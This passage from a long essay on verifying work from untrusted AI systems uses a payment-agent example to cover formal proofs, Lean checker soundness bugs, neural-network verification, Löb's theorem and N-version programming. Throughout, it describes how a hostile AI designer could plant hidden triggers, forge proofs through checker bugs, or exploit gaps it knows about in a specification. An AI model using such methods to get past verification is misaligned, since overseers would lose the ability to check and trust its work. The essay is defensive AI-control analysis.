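2. If the invariant holds and *i* < *n*, it still holds after one more pass. The number *i* + 1 is at most *n* because *i* was less than *n*. If the pass sets *found* to true, then *account* = *list*[*i*], and *i* is less than *i* + 1. If *found* was true already, the earlier *j* still works. Since 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, the program also reads only inside the list.
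3. If the loop has ended and *found* is true, the account is on the list. The loop ends only when *i* is at least *n*, so *i* equals *n*, and the invariant provides a *j* below *n* with *account* = *list*[*j*].

The company doesn't have to trust the designer's invariant. If the invariant is false, the first or second part fails. If it is true but too weak, such as 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* alone, the third part fails.

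Suppose the designer adds the hash test before the last line, so that a secret memo sets *found* to true. The verification condition then includes the claim that whenever a memo passes the test, the account is on the list. If the designer knows a memo that passes, this claim is false and has no proof. If the designer stored a random value and believes that no memo matches it, the claim may be true, but nobody knows a feasible way to prove it. The company rejects the program in both cases, without having to find a memo that passes.

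This is consistent with the theorems on obfuscation and undetectable backdoors, which apply to a reviewer who has only the design. A proof gives the reviewer additional evidence, which a designer can produce for some sound designs but no flawed ones. The source code and random bits that the company could demand with an obfuscated program are evidence of the same kind.

Necula and Lee's proofs are about machine code, so they also protect the company from the oracle's compiler. If the compiler left out the lookup, the verification condition that the company's tool computes from the executable would be false. The company has to trust its own tool and checker, but no compiler.

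### Why Rice's theorem still holds

A proof checker always reaches a verdict and, if its logic is sound, never accepts an unsafe agent. This is compatible with Rice's theorem because the checker decides only whether a particular text proves that the agent is safe, so it rejects a safe agent whose proof is missing or contains a mistake.

In any sound formal system the company chooses, some safe agents have no proof of safety. If they all had one, the company could eventually confirm every safe agent by running the checker on every possible text, but no procedure can do that without also confirming some unsafe agents.

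The designer can usually avoid such agents by writing the program with the proof in mind. The agent that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem is safe, but its designer would have to submit a formal proof of that theorem with it, which is much harder than deleting the search.

### Proposals for AI systems

Several authors have proposed using proofs to get trustworthy work from an untrusted AI system. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) regard existing computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas, as primitive oracles for mathematics. These systems are fast but don't prove their answers. For example, a system that simplifies √(*x*²) to *x* is wrong when *x* is negative. Theorem provers are reliable but laborious to use.

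Sarma and Hay recommend connecting computer algebra systems to theorem provers, and warn that a more general AI system could exploit flaws in an algebra component to mislead its users. This works best when answers are easy to check. For example, if an algebra system factors a polynomial, a theorem prover only has to multiply the factors to check the result.

*Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI*, a 2022 forum post by Barstad, suggests asking an untrusted system for narrow programs that are as easy as possible to verify, instead of for answers or a complete agent. People could then use the verified programs to help verify more ambitious ones. A commenter liked the idea of machine-checkable proofs but doubted their usefulness, because writing the right specification is among the hardest parts of the work and seems risky to leave to an unfriendly AI. This objection is weak for the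 payment agent, because the company can write the one-line requirement itself, but it gets stronger as the programs in Barstad's plan become more ambitious.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose requiring proofs for all powerful AI. Under their proposal, "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." People, with AI assistance, would write the specification. Hardware would run only programs that came with a valid proof. They expect neural networks to be too messy to verify, so they would use the networks to discover methods and then have other AI systems rewrite those methods as ordinary code.

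Tegmark and Omohundro argue that requiring such proofs is the only path to guaranteed control of AI. They reason that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. They are right that a violation must exist if no proof does, because one can always prove a true safety property of a finite machine by listing every possible run. But the list may be far too long to write down, and unless NP equals coNP, some safe machines have no proof that is much shorter. Failure to find a proof is therefore weak evidence of a flaw, though it may still be a good reason not to run the machine.

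*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines several such proposals into a general framework with three components. The safety specification is a mathematical description of acceptable effects. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier provides a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not.

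The payment agent's requirement needs almost no world model, since it concerns only the orders the agent sends. A requirement that the company never lose money to fraud would need a model of banks, suppliers and thieves. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A property that holds in the model then holds in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If an agent handles a thousand invoices a day and each invoice is one step, an ε of one in a million guarantees only about a 69 percent probability that the property holds for a year. An ε of one in a billion guarantees 99.96 percent.

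They also rank verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read and understand, with ordinary tests near the bottom. They argue that level 9, a machine-checked proof of any length, is good enough because people then have to understand only the checker, which may be a few hundred lines long.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training a specialized AI system to write the proofs. It would interact only with a theorem prover and learn only mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the outside world and have little opportunity to cause harm. The AI systems that have since become very good at writing proofs are instead powerful general models. The company would have to assume that such a model understands what its proof is for, but this doesn't affect whether the checker accepts a given proof.

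### What it costs to demand a proof

Proofs about software used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Its developers spent roughly 20 person-years proving that it meets its specification, an effort that would have been hard to justify for ordinary business software such as an invoice program.

By 2025, AI systems could do much of this work on small programs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a machine-checkable proof. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers that fill in many steps, whereas in Lean the model usually has to write out more of the proof.

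The strongest evidence since then comes from mathematics. In summer 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems by an internal version of its Astra model, which also wrote the formal proofs in Lean. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. This figure excludes the formal proofs, and Willison (2026) reads it as the cost per solution. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that readers can find out what the release establishes by reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

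On November 24, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since 1979. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Anthropic's formal proof has 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's has 440,000. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Claude wrote Anthropic's proof, the accompanying paper and the Lean version.

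The same day, OpenAI released its proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, meaning that the fastest method for multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 arithmetic operations. OpenAI's paper is 111 pages long, but Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the file that states the formal theorem as short and readable. The file defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts their operations, and states that the exponent equals 9/4. The theorem in OpenAI's paper also allows division.

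Within two weeks, outsiders had checked the formal proof without having to follow the argument. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports rebuilding all 592 modules of the proof and running them through two checkers, one written in C++ and one in Rust. Both accepted all 95,910 definitions and theorems. A company with a long proof about its payment agent could likewise read the safety policy closely and run two checkers instead of reading the proof.

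A system that can formalize a new theorem of this size should have no trouble with the lookup loop, whose proof takes three short steps. It is less certain to succeed with larger software, where proofs contain fewer deep ideas but many more routine cases, and have to change whenever the program does. Difficult proofs can also be expensive. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimated that OpenAI used $1 million to $2 million of computing to formalize its result on the equations of fluid flow. That would be far too much to spend on an invoice program, but a modest expense for an agent that controlled a power grid.

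Even in mathematics, where statements are precise from the start, much AI work comes without a formal proof. OpenAI's collection held 730 manuscripts in late November, and about 42 percent of the main results had formal proofs, according to 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026). OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts in October because of a sign error, and Maier notes that none of them had been formalized. A reader who accepted only formally proved results would have avoided all three, but would also have rejected more than half of the collection.

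## What a checked proof leaves unproved

A checked proof establishes one formal statement, provided the checker and everything it depends on work correctly. A company can have a valid proof and still lose money if the statement doesn't capture what the company wanted, or if the proof relies on an assumption that turns out to be false.

### Gaps in the specification

If the company's policy for the control program had left out the rule against changing the approved list, an agent could add a thief's account to the list, pay it, and then delete the entry. Each payment would go to an account that was on the list at the time, so the agent would meet the specification and its designer could submit a valid proof.

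Forbidding the agent to change the list closes this gap, but an agent that can send email could still ask the clerk who keeps the list to add the account. The company could keep adding prohibitions without ever knowing whether they were complete. It is safer to specify everything the agent may do and forbid the rest. If the agent can only send payment orders in a fixed format to listed accounts, or hold an invoice, it can neither edit the list nor write to the clerk. This works because paying invoices takes few kinds of action.

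*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote in Lean. The agents proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, then decompressing the result, gives back the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged. A programmer had Claude run more than 105 million tests on the program, and Claude found no memory errors in the proved code. But nobody had proved anything about the part that opens archive files, and a 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes made that part run out of memory and crash. Claude also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.

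Tegmark and Omohundro propose that people write the specification. This is easy for a rule about listed accounts but much harder when the oracle understands the field better than the company does, because the oracle may not mention a gap it knows about. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behavior face fundamental as well as practical limits.

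The company can still let the oracle suggest extra requirements, because adding one never makes an unacceptable design acceptable, as long as nobody changes the existing requirements or the definitions they use. But a hostile oracle could suggest requirements that exclude the sound designs and leave only those with a flaw the specification misses. The company could also ask several AI systems for designs that meet the specification but do something the company would hate. People can often judge such an example easily, even if they would never have thought of it. The specification may still have a gap even if nobody finds one.

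### Proofs about a model of the world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world, and that plans for guaranteed safe AI underestimate the difference. For example, engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that the computer's transistors would work. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

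A proof about the landing would need a model of everything else that could go wrong. Dickson expects such models to be out of reach for the most serious AI threats. To prove a new virus harmless, for example, somebody would have to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The data needed to start a simulation of the whole body are also missing. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain.

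Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would help much with models until it was far beyond human experts, which would be too late. AI has since become very good at proofs, but that does not show whether it can help much with models, which also depend on measurements that nobody has made.

Dickson's last objection is that a proof about a machine is no evidence that the machine in front of the buyer matches the one described in the proof. The company has the same problem with software, since an executable may not match its source, but hardware is much harder to compare. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require intensive and continuous inspection.

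One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the proposals make. Proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a body, since the synthesizer can compare each order with a list. This is a good answer for listed pathogens, but it doesn't cover new ones. Dickson also quotes a passage in which Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk of harm from any sequence, a much harder problem.

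In the comments on Dickson's article, Omohundro replied that engineers don't need a method that can verify every system, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that engineering models rest on those laws. Another commenter objected that nobody can use the fundamental laws to work out in detail how water freezes without observing it, and that engineers cope by building in large safety margins. This objection is strong even if Omohundro is right about the laws, because a proof needs a model that people can compute with.

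When someone asked whether the aim was to prove that a brain-like system would always act safely, Omohundro described the narrower aim of protecting software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI. Dickson's objections have less force here because much of what would be protected already consists of symbols. But as the questioner pointed out, a hostile AI system could act outside the protected infrastructure.

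Software is also hard to verify when the requirement concerns its effects on other software. A commenter who strongly supports proof-carrying code gave the example of a program whose harmless-looking messages trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover that server too. Similarly, a payment order to a listed account might contain a reference text that crashes the bank's software. The company could reduce the risk by allowing only invoice numbers in that field, but no proof about the agent alone can exclude it.

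### Faults in the checker

A proof checker can have bugs too. The most dangerous kind is a soundness bug, which lets the checker accept a proof of something false. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a designer who could get the checker to accept one contradiction could "prove" that any payment agent was safe.

In summer 2026, researchers reported five ways to get a contradiction past Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, four of which they found with the help of AI. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug that Lean's developers fixed on July 22 (Lean, 2026). Exploiting it required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who could do that already had simpler ways to cheat.

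Ramana Kumar found a more serious bug, which Lean's developers fixed six days later. The bug could be exploited even with comparator, the tool they recommend for proofs that might be dishonest. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one that its developers had only just fixed. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs and pass both checkers.

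Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more bugs, found with the company's internal models, and Lean published the fixes in September. Nanoda rejected the false proofs that relied on one of the bugs but accepted the false proof that relied on another. A third checker, lean4lean, probably would not have accepted that proof. The remaining bug was in Lean's runtime, so it did not affect checkers that run on other software.

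All three of Selsam's bugs need deliberately constructed input, so an honest mathematician is very unlikely to run into them. But a hostile oracle might look for similar bugs, and an AI system that is good at mathematics may be good at finding them. The company can use AI to search for them too, but the oracle needs only one that the company has missed.

Several independent checkers make the oracle's task harder, because one false proof has to pass them all. Kumar's proof and the bug that nanoda shared show that two may not be enough. As with a second compiler, the company can choose another checker after the proof arrives. It can also keep the proof and recheck it whenever somebody fixes a bug in a checker, since the fix may expose a forged proof but should not make a genuine one fail. For a program as simple as the lookup loop, the company could require a proof in a simpler language with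 a very short checker, such as Metamath.

A proof can also mislead when the kernel works correctly. The author may have added an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof, or changed a definition so that the theorem no longer means what it seems to. For example, if "approved account" is defined as any account with a number, a proof that the agent pays only approved accounts shows only that every account it pays has a number.

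Lean's guidance on validating proofs treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. It recommends listing the axioms a theorem depends on, which should normally include only three standard ones. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows why this is useful. The firm used GPT-5.6 to find a text function whose compiled version behaved differently from its logical definition, then used the contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. Lean's editor marked the proof as finished, but the list of axioms had a fourth entry, which showed that the proof relied on the compiler.

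To guard against altered definitions, the company should itself write the theorem statement and definitions in a separate file. Comparator then builds the designer's proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly the company's statement. According to Lean's documentation, the company still has to trust the logic, the kernel, comparator and the isolation, and the statement must contain no mistakes.

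### Proofs about neural networks

The proof about the control program holds whatever the classifier outputs. Proving properties of the classifier itself is much harder, although specialized tools can do it for some networks.

Most of the leading tools start with a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer through the network, a range that must contain each unit's output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of how the simplest version loses precision. Let *x* and *y* each lie between −1 and 1. Then *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* each lie between −2 and 2. A tool that adds these ranges as though they were unrelated gets a range of −4 to 4 for the total, but the total is 2*x*, which lies between −2 and 2. The same kind of error occurs when the Linux verifier rejects a safe program.

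Better tools keep track of how each result depends on the original inputs. If the final range is still too wide, they split the problem into cases, such as whether a unit outputs zero. The number of cases can double with every unit. Memory also limits these tools. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 gigabytes, before the tool stores any of its own calculations.

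An annual competition compares the tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved the required property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. But the participants helped choose the problems, so the company should not expect the same success with an arbitrary network.

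Many of the problems concerned local robustness, meaning robustness around one particular input. Others required an output to stay within certain limits, or to rise whenever an input rose. The largest network had 138 million weights. Language models are usually transformers, and the competition's benchmark for vision transformers used two networks with between 68,000 and 76,000 weights. An open language model such as Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion weights, more than 400,000 times as many.

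Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5 percent of a set of small photographs correctly, and the winning tool could certify 66 percent of the photographs against changes of up to 2 shades out of 255 in every pixel. Another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 shades, classified only 57.2 percent correctly, and the tool could certify 35.5 percent.

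A proof of local robustness for each invoice in the company's records would rule out small triggers on those pages, but not larger triggers or triggers on future invoices. The company would prefer a proof that the classifier never approves a forged invoice, but nobody knows how to define a forged invoice in terms of black and white pixels.

Language models have the same problem with a far greater variety of inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier limited to querying a model may have to try every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification has to restrict the inputs to a formally described set, such as texts that follow a fixed pattern.

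The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, although real networks round their results. The competition does not yet require proofs that a separate checker could confirm, though the organizers consider this a longer-term goal. For now, a company that relies on such a result usually has to trust the whole verification tool.

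Tegmark suggests avoiding the network altogether. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes what he calls a toy example, in which an automated method examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. The researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. The method seems promising for tasks that a short algorithm can perform, but nobody knows whether reading scanned invoices is such a task.

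### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center is looking for something weaker than proof, which it calls a heuristic explanation. It wants to estimate how a network behaves from its structure, treating quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. Suppose a classifier fails only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one page in 100,000. The estimated failure rate is then one in 10 billion, which is far too low to measure with a million tests. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic explanation can be overturned by new information. In this example, the estimate would rise if somebody showed that the signals tend to occur together.

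The Alignment Research Center's recent work builds on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton, describes it as the claim that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the principle has led to many concrete problems to work on and faster progress. The center has developed methods that compete with sampling on some mathematical problems, and has helped launch a public contest to improve its estimates for networks with random weights. Those networks have not learned any task, so this work is still far from applying to a trained invoice classifier.

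The method would also have to detect dangerous behavior that contributes nothing to a network's normal performance. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether it could do this without spending effort on countless irrelevant details. In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to the center wrote that the center now had much clearer answers to most such questions. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director calls the whole agenda an ambitious bet.

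A hostile designer could exploit the assumption that quantities are unrelated. In the control program that compares memos with 256 stored bits, a working memo would seem almost impossible if an estimate treated the bits as random. But the estimate would be completely wrong if the designer had produced the bits from a secret seed. No efficient method can detect that, so a low estimate is much weaker evidence than a proof when the designer may be hostile.

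### Agents that rely on their own proofs

Suppose the company allows an agent to replace itself with a new version if it can prove in a formal system *F* that the new version is safe. The new version may do the same with its own successor. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult. For any statement *P*, if *F* proves "if *F* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *F* proves *P*. So unless *F* can prove *P*, it cannot prove that a proof of *P* in *F* would be correct.

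Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose *F* proves "if *F* proves *P*, then *P* is true". Adding the axiom "*P* is false" to *F* gives a larger system that can prove that *F* does not prove *P*. If *F* does not prove *P*, adding "*P* is false" can't cause a contradiction, so the larger system can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So "*P* is false" contradicts *F*, which means that *F* proves *P*.

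Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-improving agents in 2013. An agent can't foresee everything a more capable successor will do. It would like to conclude that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor acts only when *F* proves an action safe. But this requires a proof in *F* that *F*'s own proofs are correct, even for actions the agent hasn't examined, and Löb's theorem rules that out in general. The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but then every generation would have to use a weaker system than the last.

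One partial solution researchers have proposed is model polymorphism, in which an agent proves an action safe for some number of further steps without specifying the number (Creighton, 2019, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, an interview with Ramana Kumar). Kumar's team tried to implement this for simple agents in a simulated world. They built much of the necessary software but found the full proof a massive undertaking.

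An outside reviewer such as the company is in a better position than the agent because it can assume that *F* is consistent, as it already does whenever it relies on a proof in *F*. This assumption is enough for the rule about listed accounts. If *F* proved that an unsafe version was safe, the run leading to the forbidden payment would also give a proof in *F* that the version was unsafe, so *F* would be inconsistent. The company can therefore conclude that every version with a safety proof in *F* is safe, even though *F* can't prove this general statement.

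The obstacle matters when the agent has to approve successors that can approve further successors. Giving the agent the company's extra assumption only postpones the problem, since the stronger system can't guarantee its own proofs either. The company can avoid the problem by leaving approval to an outside checker that no version of the agent can change. Each proof then concerns only what one version does with invoices, and no version has to rely on another's reasoning.

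## Comparing the work of independent designers

The company could ask several AI systems to design a payment agent from the same specification, without letting them communicate, and run the agents side by side. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of separately written programs. Each program receives the same input, and a voter uses the output that most of them agree on. A flaw in one design would then do no harm unless the others had it too.

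Diverse double-compiling ends by comparing two files that should be identical bit for bit. Two honest payment agents may have hardly a line in common, so comparing their texts is pointless. The company has to compare their behavior instead, which doesn't show how they would behave on inputs they haven't received.

A disagreement between programs is useful even if nobody knows which one is right, as long as there is a safe way to respond. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. Similarly, the payment company can hold the invoice when the results differ.

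The method works best if the programs fail independently. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures are unrelated, at least two of the three will fail on only about three inputs in a million.

### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson doubted this assumption because they suspected that people make the same mistakes even when they work apart. They had 27 students at two American universities write programs for a simplified missile-defense problem. Each program had to read up to 100 radar points, evaluate 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

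Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been about 127 inputs with multiple failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

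One shared mistake involved three points on a straight line. The angle at any one of them is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two, and zero otherwise. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had already tested.

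Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several former students criticized the experiment. They called it a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and pointed to a UCLA experiment with a stricter process that had found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because voting breaks down when programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that too.

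The best evidence in the reply is a later study led by NASA, in which one of the critics took part. The study used 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

Neither study shows that voting is useless. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes, the majority was wrong on about 0.004 percent of inputs on average, roughly 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

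### Why programs written apart fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a specification, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. If the company picks two of these programs at random, both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)², because the two picks are independent. The overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ(*x*)² over the inputs that arrive in use. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

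average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The average of θ is the mean failure rate of a single program. If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of that average. The variance of θ measures how much inputs vary in difficulty. It is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications.

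Suppose that 1 percent of invoices are difficult, that 10 percent of programs fail on each difficult invoice, and that none fail on the rest. The mean failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one invoice in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If the first program fails, the invoice must be difficult, so the second program has a 10 percent chance of failing on it, not 0.1 percent.

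The same reasoning applies to larger groups. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than one input in a billion, but under their model it takes 17 programs to reach that rate. Adding programs can even make the vote less reliable. If 60 percent of programs fail on a particular input, a majority vote among three is wrong on that input 64.8 percent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 percent as the number of programs grows.

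Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments can't justify the assumption that separately designed programs fail independently at the failure rates life-critical software needs. American aviation authorities allow a critical system at most one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

The formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs from different populations, replacing the variance with a covariance. The two populations could be human programmers and AI systems, for example. The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one group tend to be easy for the other, and joint failures are then rarer than independence predicts. The benefit of asking several AI systems therefore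 depends on how much their weaknesses differ.

### How similar AI systems' mistakes are

The evidence so far indicates that models from independent designers have quite similar weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a set of four-option questions, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even if their makers and architectures differed.

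Models from different suppliers do not necessarily make independent errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement of a direct connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

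κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. A value of zero means no more agreement than independence would produce. Across 130 models, similarity to models from other developers rose with accuracy. The same pattern of shared error appears in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

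Experiments with code are closer to the company's problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. About 66 percent of pairs of solutions failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. A vote among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results only from 88 to 91 percent. This was 44 percent of the gain that would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently, and it fell to 24 percent when all five came from the same model. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

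In this experiment, stronger models had fewer failures in common with other models, which seems to contradict the two studies of multiple-choice questions. But Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed on the same input, while the other studies also considered whether two models gave the same wrong answer. Stronger models might fail together less often but give the same wrong answer more often when they do. For the company, identical wrong answers are the worst case, because the voter can't detect them.

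Most of the models in these studies are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models available in June, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, so no vote among them could have answered those correctly. That is a small number of problems, and an error in the answer key or the grading would look the same as a shared failure.

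Chen also proves that correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose each of three programs fails half the time, and the first two fail independently. If the third fails exactly when just one of the other two does, all three never fail together. If it fails exactly when both or neither of the others do, all three fail together on a quarter of inputs. In both cases, any two of the programs fail independently. A company that has compared its designers only in pairs therefore doesn't know how often they will all be wrong at once.

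*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. The 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language produced 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests. The table compares the two experiments, each with a million inputs.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
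| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | about 127 | about 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a vote among three | about 40 | 131 |

More than half of the AI-written programs never failed, but many of the others contained the same mistake. Two of the conditions require finding the smallest circle that contains three given points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by models from several companies. Voting therefore reduced failures only about threefold, compared with 17-fold for the students' programs.

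Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They emphasize that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. But 10,296 of those 11,844 groups include at least two programs that never failed on their own, so a majority vote was bound to be right. Voting removed every failure in only 1,548 of the other 7,000 possible groups. The evidence does support the more modest claim that voting protects against an unusually bad program. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times.

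### Designers who may be hostile

These averages assume that inputs arrive by chance. In the example with difficult invoices, a thief who could recognize the difficult ones would have a 1 percent chance of fooling two programs at once on each attempt, a hundred times the average rate. A hostile designer can raise that chance much further by building in a trigger.

With three agents and a majority vote, one hostile designer can't force a payment if the other two agents work properly, but two hostile designers can. The company is better protected if it pays only when all three agents agree. A single agent that never approves a payment to an unlisted account would then prevent all such payments. One bad agent could also hold every invoice, but the company would soon notice and could replace the agent. The rule works because holding an invoice does little harm. It would not suit an aircraft's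 controls, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing.

Cryptographers have a similar result for long computations, called refereed delegation, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum set out in a 2013 paper. A checker with little computing power asks two parties to run an agreed program on an agreed input. If they report the same result, the checker accepts it. Otherwise, it asks both for a short fingerprint of the computation's state at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the parties diverged in the second half. If not, they diverged in the first. The checker keeps halving the interval until it finds a single step where the parties agree on the state before but not on the state after. It then runs that step itself to find out which party lied.

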